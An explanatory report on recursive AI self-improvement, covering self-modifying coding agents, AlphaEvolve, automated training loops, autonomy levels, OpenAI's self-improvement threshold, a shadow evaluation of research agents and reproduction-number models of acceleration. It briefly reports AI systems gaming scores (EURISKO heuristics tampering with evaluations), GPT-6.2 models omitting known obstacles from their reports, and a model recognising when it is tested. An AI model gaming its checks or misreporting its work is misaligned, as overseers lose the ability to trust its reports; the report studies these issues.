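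After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents found better ways to edit files, handle long contexts and review their own work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think the language models had probably seen SWE-bench in training but were less likely to have seen Polyglot.

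They also removed two parts of the design, one at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the modifications, so new agents never used their improved abilities to write the next ones. The other version had no archive, and each new agent built on the latest one. The full DGM did better than both. The first comparison matters more here because it suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at producing further agents.

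*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers revise an improved improver twice, once with the knowledge it has gained and once with that knowledge frozen. The new version must also beat the improver that produced it. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, requires a series of successors that can each make comparable further improvements with less work. A rising score is not enough to show this, since even the self-compiling compiler gets faster for a few passes.

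The DGM's base model and its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed. Some later systems relax these limits. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do, so an agent that is mediocre at coding can still get credit for producing good descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications.

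### AlphaEvolve's savings

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied a similar loop to practical problems. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps a database of promising versions to build on.

One of its programs schedules jobs in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969.

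AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster Gemini training helps produce the models that will propose its future edits. But the saving was only 1%, and it would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time. The developers called the gains moderate and said each round of this feedback loop took months.

AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate. It therefore suits scheduling and matrix multiplication, where a computer can quickly check how much time a program saves. It is much less suitable for choosing a research direction that may take years to produce results.

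### A-Evolve-Training

Editing a harness does not change the model's weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that changes how a model is trained. In each of four rounds, eight coding agents started from the same human-checked training code. One ran it unchanged as a comparison, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training method. A separate agent then used the results to rewrite the instructions for the next round, called the search policy.

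The system trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public reasoning competition. The model's score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which placed it eighth of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly by training the model on equation puzzles, where it had been weak, but the competition score hardly moved. The system then stopped treating a higher internal score as the goal and looked for changes that might lower that score but raise the competition score. Shi and colleagues regard this as both a better training recipe and a discovery about how to do the research.

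However, people had supplied much of what made that discovery possible. In instructions the system could not edit, they had already told it to trust the competition score over the internal one and to treat a gap between them as a warning. The result also comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated. Some of the final gain may reflect fitting to the public leaderboard, which the system checked between rounds.

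The Nemotron model also didn't become the agent that ran the next round, so the experiment wasn't a closed loop. Each round started again from the original training code, and only lessons carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried giving agents specialised roles and letting them build on one another's unfinished work, as a human team might. Unnoticed variations built up until it was impossible to tell which changes had helped.

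ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also relies heavily on human guidance. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that it improved an attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, by 0.97 points on a standard test, compared with 0.34 for a human design. But Xu Weixian, one of its researchers, said people always supplied the initial purpose and core ideas, and that the system's strength was exploring quickly in the direction they set.

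### Where the capacities came from

The table shows who or what supplied each of the five capacities. "Program" means the parts the loop could change, and "software" means the fixed code around them.

| Design | Memory | Learning | Generalisation | World-modelling | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth rule | Program: settings and step size | Software: the rule | People: the rule's assumption | None | Software: random nudges |
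| EURISKO | Program: concepts and heuristics | Program: new heuristics and scores | People: starting heuristics | People: battle simulator | Program, with Lenat's help |
| Gödel machine (never built in full) | Program: code and proofs | Program: proven rewrites | People: starting assumptions | People: starting assumptions | Program: proof search |
| STOP | Program: improver's code | Program: rewritten improver | Base model | Base model | Base model proposes; program directs |
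| DGM | Software: archive of agents | Program: edits to its code | Base model | Base model | Base model proposes; software selects |
| AlphaEvolve | Software: database of programs | Software: keeps promising versions | Base model | Base model | Base model proposes; software selects |
| A-Evolve-Training | Program: policy and failed ideas | Program: revised policy | Base model | Base model | Base model proposes; program directs |

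People wrote or chose the test in every case. The language-model systems also got nearly all their ability to generalise, and whatever world model they had, from a model that someone else had trained at great expense. Their loops are simple because the hardest parts already existed.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) recommends reporting two numbers for any self-improvement result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported. By these measures, the one-fifth rule produces a small gain from very few imports, while the DGM produces a much larger gain but depends on an enormous import.

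### Does self-improvement require introspection?

Some researchers think every self-improving system must reach a certain minimum. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, below which a system accumulates errors and its gains level off or reverse, and above which it can keep improving. They think the threshold is introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct faults.

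The starting point is von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself. It has a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints, a controller, and a blueprint of all three. The machine uses the blueprint to build a second machine, then gives it a copy of the blueprint. A program can print its own source code in the same way, using a stored template both as instructions and as text to insert.

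A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 makes this general. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified version, the theorem guarantees that some program does all this to its own code. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish.

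So programs that simulate, judge and modify themselves are possible. The theorem does not show that they make good changes, since it holds even if the scoring is poor. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a program needs this kind of self-description to be able to direct changes to every part of itself. They only conjecture the broader threshold. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, so a system past the threshold would still need outside tests or further assumptions.

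Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that today's models have only "quasi-introspection", but their evidence is indirect. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it. But a model that can describe itself well could still fail in these ways because it lacks a reliable test of its answers.

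STOP makes the proposed threshold less convincing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both received the improver's complete code, but only GPT-4 made it better, apparently because it proposed better changes. Software can also easily get a complete description of itself. The DGM can read all the code it is allowed to edit, and a program can copy the file containing a model's weights. It is harder to predict what a change to those weights would do, but even that isn't always necessary, because backpropagation improves weights without the model understanding itself.

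Natural selection is also a problem for the idea. Animals carry and copy a genetic description of themselves, as in von Neumann's design, but none of them simulates its genome to find faults. Brains still improved, because genetic changes were tested by whether the animals carrying them survived. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could reply that their conjecture concerns systems that direct their own changes, unlike natural selection. The threshold would then be a minimum only for that kind of improvement, not for improvement in general.

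### Five levels of autonomy

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which divides AI self-improvement into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at the lowest level only carries out improvement procedures that people designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself. At higher levels it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. At the top level, it keeps refining the methods that improve AI.

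These levels describe how much people have handed over to the system. They don't specify how much memory or learning ability a system needs to reach a higher level, or show that systems at higher levels improve faster. For example, a system could choose its own training data and get steadily worse. A program using the one-fifth rule would rank at the bottom because it follows a fixed human procedure, yet it measurably improves its own method of improvement.

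*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats autonomy and strength of evidence as separate questions. Its own evidence scale rises from adaptation that lasts only for the current task to lasting gains in ability, then to changes in the improvement process that successors inherit, and finally to a measured gain in the improver itself. *The Last AI Built by Humans* is more useful for describing systems than for setting a threshold. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), for example, places its robot-training loop at the first three levels and explicitly does not claim the fifth.

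Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a much higher minimum in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* He says a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That may be right for a system that has to operate indefinitely without people and their equipment. But it is too strict for a shorter series of improvements, since the DGM raised its score without changing its weights or hardware.

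### The minimum depends on the test

*MetaRSI / RSI2* claims that verification, rather than capability, determines where self-improvement can work, because a loop can only operate in fields where it can check its results. The examples support part of this. AlphaEvolve succeeded where a computer could score every candidate, and EURISKO ran into problems when a heuristic could tamper with the scores. But capability also mattered in STOP, where two of the three models made the improver worse even though all three used the same test.

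Better proposals and faster tests can partly replace each other. If one proposal in a million helps, a program needs about a million tests on average to find a good one. Running them one after another takes less than 12 days if each test takes a second, but about 19,000 years if each test is a training run that lasts a week. If one proposal in 20 helps, finding a good one with week-long tests takes about 20 weeks on average.

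So none of the proposed thresholds is a minimum for every program. A first improvement requires a part that can change, somewhere to keep the change, and a test that favours better versions often enough. Random changes are enough when tests take little time and compute. They would almost certainly have failed in A-Evolve-Training, which made only 28 experimental attempts in four rounds. Its coding agents could get useful results from so few attempts because their base models already contained a lot of knowledge about training language models.

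## Which missing abilities still hold self-improvement back?

People set the goal and chose the test for the coding agents in A-Evolve-Training. To automate AI research, an AI system would also have to pick promising questions, notice when an approach isn't working, and judge which results are worth building into the next model. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the programming at the leading companies, but there was far less evidence that it could do the rest.

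### How much of the work AI does

Most of the available figures come from the companies that build the models, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure who decides what the code should do. If an engineer has an idea and Claude writes 900 of the 1,000 lines needed to try it, Claude's share is 90%.

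Another of Anthropic's measures tracks automated AI research more directly. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Even if the estimate is accurate, Claude did not lead most of the work.

Anthropic also found no lasting doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with AI's high share of the code, because programming is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 for programming, 40 for waiting on experiments and 20 for planning and checking. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days. Even if programming took no time, the project would take 60 days, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to shorten the experiments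 or take over some of the planning and checking.

OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully still needed human intervention.

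AI is also taking a larger part in training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, other models had a significant role in supervising a new model's training for the first time. Supervision could mean anything from grading answers to deciding when to stop a run, so it is unclear how much human work this replaced.

### OpenAI's High threshold

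A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Four months earlier, none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached that threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model meeting the threshold that it has deployed externally, so an internal model could have reached it earlier.

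OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines two relevant thresholds in its April 2025 version. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Critical requires either an AI research scientist with superhuman ability or a speedup, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. By these definitions, a model can reach High while people still direct all the research. Only Critical corresponds to automated AI research, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not receive that rating for self-improvement.

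The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is thezvi, describes the five tests behind the rating.

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Study the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Identifying the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program for a calculation on an OpenAI chip | The same output as a reference program, but faster |
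| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | Reaching a set accuracy in less time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Give an existing model further training | Better results on a set task, within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a model on data from a competition | Accurate predictions on new examples, ranked against reference solutions |

Mowshowitz was struck by how far the NanoGPT result had risen, and took it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful. He thinks the tests don't give a very good picture by themselves, but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. Any test of this model may be somewhat less trustworthy, though, because OpenAI found that it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

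All five tests give the model a clear task and a definite way to succeed. None requires it to choose a research question or decide when to abandon one. The model could therefore do very well on them and still be a poor independent researcher.

### The shadow evaluation

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested independent research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). In this "shadow evaluation", AI agents investigated the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't recall the answers from their training data.

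The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, including writing the code, running the experiments and producing results. But the researchers who wrote the two original papers rejected both pieces of work. The agents had persisted with approaches that weren't working and failed to act on criticism. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar, so the weakness wasn't limited to one company's model.

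Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI research would succeed. The judges had their own answers to the same questions, which made them unusually well informed but might have made them less receptive to a different approach. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer systems may do better.

Still, the evaluation fits with OpenAI's High rating better than it might seem to. The agents succeeded at engineering, which is most of what OpenAI's tests measure. They failed at decisions that those tests leave out, and better engineering would not have helped an agent that was working on the wrong thing.

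### Which capacity falls short?

Continuing with a dead end looks like a failure of search, because the agent doesn't compare its present approach with the alternatives. But the same behaviour can have other causes. Suppose an agent thinks an approach has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each experiment has a 50% chance of giving an encouraging result, and if it isn't, the chance is 10%. After three discouraging experiments, the probability that the approach is sound is

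(0.3 × 0.5³) / (0.3 × 0.5³ + 0.7 × 0.9³) = 0.07.

After three failed experiments, an agent that puts its current approach's chance of being sound at 7% should switch to another approach that still has a 30% chance. If it had forgotten the first two experiments, it would put the probability at 19% and might keep going. A bad world model could have the same effect. If the agent wrongly believed that even a sound approach gives encouraging results only 15% of the time, it would still put the probability at 27% after all three failures and see little reason to switch, even though it had remembered everything and compared its options correctly.

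When an agent ignores criticism, the failure is also hard to trace to a single missing ability. The agent may acknowledge a reviewer's objection and then carry on as before, which would be a failure to learn during a project. It may accept that something is wrong but blame the wrong step, which would be an error in credit assignment. Or it may be unable to tell serious objections from trivial ones, and correct the trivial ones because they take less work.

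Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Capacity | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses track of earlier failures | Memory | Give it a complete, searchable record |
| It expects too much from the present approach | World-modelling | Supply an expert's prediction for each experiment |
| It doesn't consider alternatives | Search | Make it compare several approaches after every few failures |
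| It understands criticism but doesn't change what it does | Learning | Train it on revisions that corrected the criticised fault |
| It can't recognise an important question | Generalisation and world-modelling | Let a researcher choose the question |

Memory is probably part of the problem in long projects, since retaining earlier reasoning made such a large difference in the short games of ARC-AGI-3. But it probably doesn't fully explain why models ignore criticism, because a model can use an objection in its context window when it decides what to do next. The two failures seem to come more from poor control of the search, which means deciding when to continue, check or switch, and from a lack of what researchers often call taste, the ability to judge which questions and results matter.

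Taste seems to depend on predicting where a line of research will lead and on generalising from earlier projects to one that differs from them all, so it isn't a sixth capacity. It is hard to train because finding out whether a research question was a good one can take months, whereas testing a program takes seconds. In the earlier example with 100 bits, a learner needed about 340 examples to find a reliable rule, even when it knew that at most three of the bits mattered. At one project a month, 340 outcomes would take 28 years. An AI company can run projects in parallel and train on records of human research, but published papers leave out most of the ideas that people considered and dropped.

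Sunehag describes a related problem with training, in which repeated testing and revision can make each part of a piece of work meet its own standard while the whole remains poor. A story, for example, may have well-written passages and still not be compelling. He suggests that developers could train models with objectives that assess the whole result, but the models giving this feedback may miss the same weaknesses.

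An enormous amount of search can sometimes compensate for missing abilities. Sunehag calls this "grind", as opposed to "grasp", which lets a system reach the same result with less work. His example is a proof that OpenAI reported in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A computer can check a fully formalised proof, so it does little harm if most attempts are useless, but research directions can't be checked this way.

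People also have to check AI agents' work for as long as the agents' reports are unreliable, however good the engineering is. According to OpenAI's card, the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An agent that isn't told about a failed experiment may repeat it, and one that isn't told about a flaw may build on a false result. OpenAI also lists misleading accounts of experiments as one way a model could corrupt the development of its successors.

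### The reproduction number

If developers solved all these problems, AI would do most of the research. Whether progress then sped up by itself would depend on how much each improvement helped to produce the next.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats this much as epidemiologists treat a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the number is below one. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for AI research:

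*R* = χ*a* / σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress, since the easier discoveries have been made. Suppose a small gain could raise research productivity by 2%, and 45% of this benefit reaches the next system. Productivity then rises by 0.9%. If the same gain makes further progress 1.5% harder, *R* is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6.

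Each gain then leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, which leads to another, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

AI's help makes the total two and a half times the first gain, but the later gains shrink toward zero. At *R* = 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before. The tenth further gain is about six times the first gain, and the total keeps growing until something brings *R* below 1.

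The weaknesses in the shadow evaluation would lower χ. If reviewers have to reject most of what AI agents produce, little of the agents' potential benefit reaches the next model. But χ doesn't measure autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory where people quickly check and use good AI contributions, and it is low in a fully automated laboratory that produces unusable results.

A company may make rapid progress while *R* is still well below 1. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up research without changing *R*. A company may also pass the threshold without noticing, because just after *R* exceeds 1, the extra growth is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress.

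The time between one model and the next limits how fast self-improvement can go. At *R* = 1.2, a gain can grow by at most 20% per development cycle, however much research takes place within each cycle. Doubling the gain takes almost two years with six-month cycles and almost one year with three-month cycles.

*R* also tends to fall as research uses up the opportunities in a given approach. In Burtsev's reference scenario, today's capability is 0, the limit of the current approach is 1, and σ is 2/(1 − *x*) once research has covered a fraction *x* of the distance between them. If χ*a* stays at 3, a value chosen here only for illustration, *R* changes as follows.

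| Share of the distance covered | Difficulty (σ) | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 33% | 3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.3 |

Self-amplification ends a third of the way to the limit. Progress continues after that, but each gain adds less than the one before. A new approach could move the limit further away and raise *R* again, as the transformer may have done for language models. But the formula for σ is an assumption, and Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts.

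Laboratories also learn from one another, so measurements from a single company could miss self-amplification in the field as a whole. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification alone. But if both make a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 in the next cycle, 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, so together they are above the threshold for self-amplification.

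### Has the number reached 1?

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues, *a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1, leads to almost the same quantity. Here *a* is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, not Burtsev's *a*. As long as it is below 1, the condition is the same as

(*b* × *c*) / (1 − *a*) > 1.

The top of the fraction is the help AI gives, and the bottom is how quickly research gets harder. In the earlier example, *b* × *c* and *a* were both 0.4, so the reproduction number is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

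The same calculation with their estimates divides the 9% rise in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the 15% needed, which gives a reproduction number of about 0.6. The next table shows how much this number depends on the productivity estimate, assuming the 15% threshold is right.

| Rise in productivity per point | Reproduction number | Total effect of a gain of 1 |
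|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 14% | 0.93 | 15 |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | No limit while the number stays there |

Close to the threshold, a small error in the estimate makes an enormous difference to the outcome. The estimate could easily be wrong, because it is what Cunningham and colleagues call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it uses reports of how much AI helps engineers. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their effect.

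The index could also mislead because it combines many abilities. AI might improve rapidly at optimising code without getting any better at other kinds of algorithmic research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the lack of progress in those other kinds could delay the feedback loop even while scores on research tests rise. They also distinguish such narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could in principle accelerate in the narrow abilities and have little effect outside the laboratory.

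AI companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last figure would be much more informative than the share of code AI writes.

### Computing power and slow experiments

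Better research ability may not help much if there isn't enough computing power to test the ideas. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and 5 of them lead to useful improvements. Ten times as many AI researchers would produce ten times as many proposals, but the laboratory could still test only 100 a month. If the extra proposals were no better than the old ones, it would still find only 5 useful improvements a month.

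AI could, however, make better use of the same number of experiments. If it learned to pick proposals so well that 10 in 100 succeeded instead of 5, progress would double without any new computers. The most it could gain this way is a factor of 20, if all 100 succeeded. How tightly computing power limits progress therefore depends partly on research taste, one of the abilities that the agents in the shadow evaluation seemed to lack.

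A laboratory can also test ideas on small models first, but the results sometimes don't carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, so it might have been slower if researchers had been limited to small experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists on that paper, had tried in 2025 to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data from leading AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. The question remains open, and it may be the most important one for whether self-improvement can start in the strongest sense.

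AIs that do research need computers too, so they compete with experiments for machines. The trend here is more favourable. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, at less than a third of the cost. If computing power per task fell as much, the same machines could do more than three times as many such tasks. But the cost figure is OpenAI's own, and it measures what customers pay, which fell partly because OpenAI cut its prices.

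Companies can use the money that better AI earns to buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in their richer models, and it could remove some of the bottlenecks. But acceleration that relied on buying more computers would not be self-sustaining, and it would be slower because chip factories and power stations take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues mention shortages of power and capital, and political and regulatory constraints, as possible limits.

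Waiting for experiments to finish is harder to avoid than a shortage of machines. If testing whether a new design works at full scale requires a three-month training run, thinking faster doesn't shorten the run. AI could skip some runs by predicting their results, but it would have to predict them for networks of sizes nobody has tried, where its world model is likely to be least reliable.

### Do good ideas run out?

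The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, largely because good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips improved exponentially for decades only because the number of people working on them also grew exponentially. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

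Thorstad also points out that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, steady gains in performance have required exponential growth in computing power. This partly depends on how people measure performance. Every 400-point gain in Elo multiplies the ratio of wins to losses by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in that ratio. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, and it's unclear which kind of measure is the right comparison.

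Self-sustaining acceleration is possible despite diminishing returns, which the reproduction number already takes into account, if AI adds research ability faster than the remaining problems get harder. For chips, a factor of 18 over roughly 20 doublings means that each doubling took about 15% more research effort than the one before. If AI software became harder to improve at the same rate, and each doubling of its efficiency allowed the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers, research effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and progress would speed up.

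That comparison is too generous to AI in at least two ways. Twice as many researchers rarely make discoveries twice as fast, since they duplicate one another's work and have to wait for the same experiments. The difficulty of improving software may also rise much faster than it did for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Researchers were still finding improvements, but their number and the computing power for their experiments also grew enormously. Studies that try to allow for such growth find that past discoveries alone don't make progress in AI software accelerate, so any acceleration would have to come from AI's own contribution to the research.

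Progress can also speed up without passing the threshold. Sunehag notes that even if each improvement takes more total work than the last, improvements may arrive faster if the amount of work being done grows quickly enough. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, recorded 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. When machines take over work that people used to do, the human effort per improvement can fall while the total work per improvement rises. From outside, this would look much like self-improvement taking off, but progress would slow down once companies stopped adding computers.
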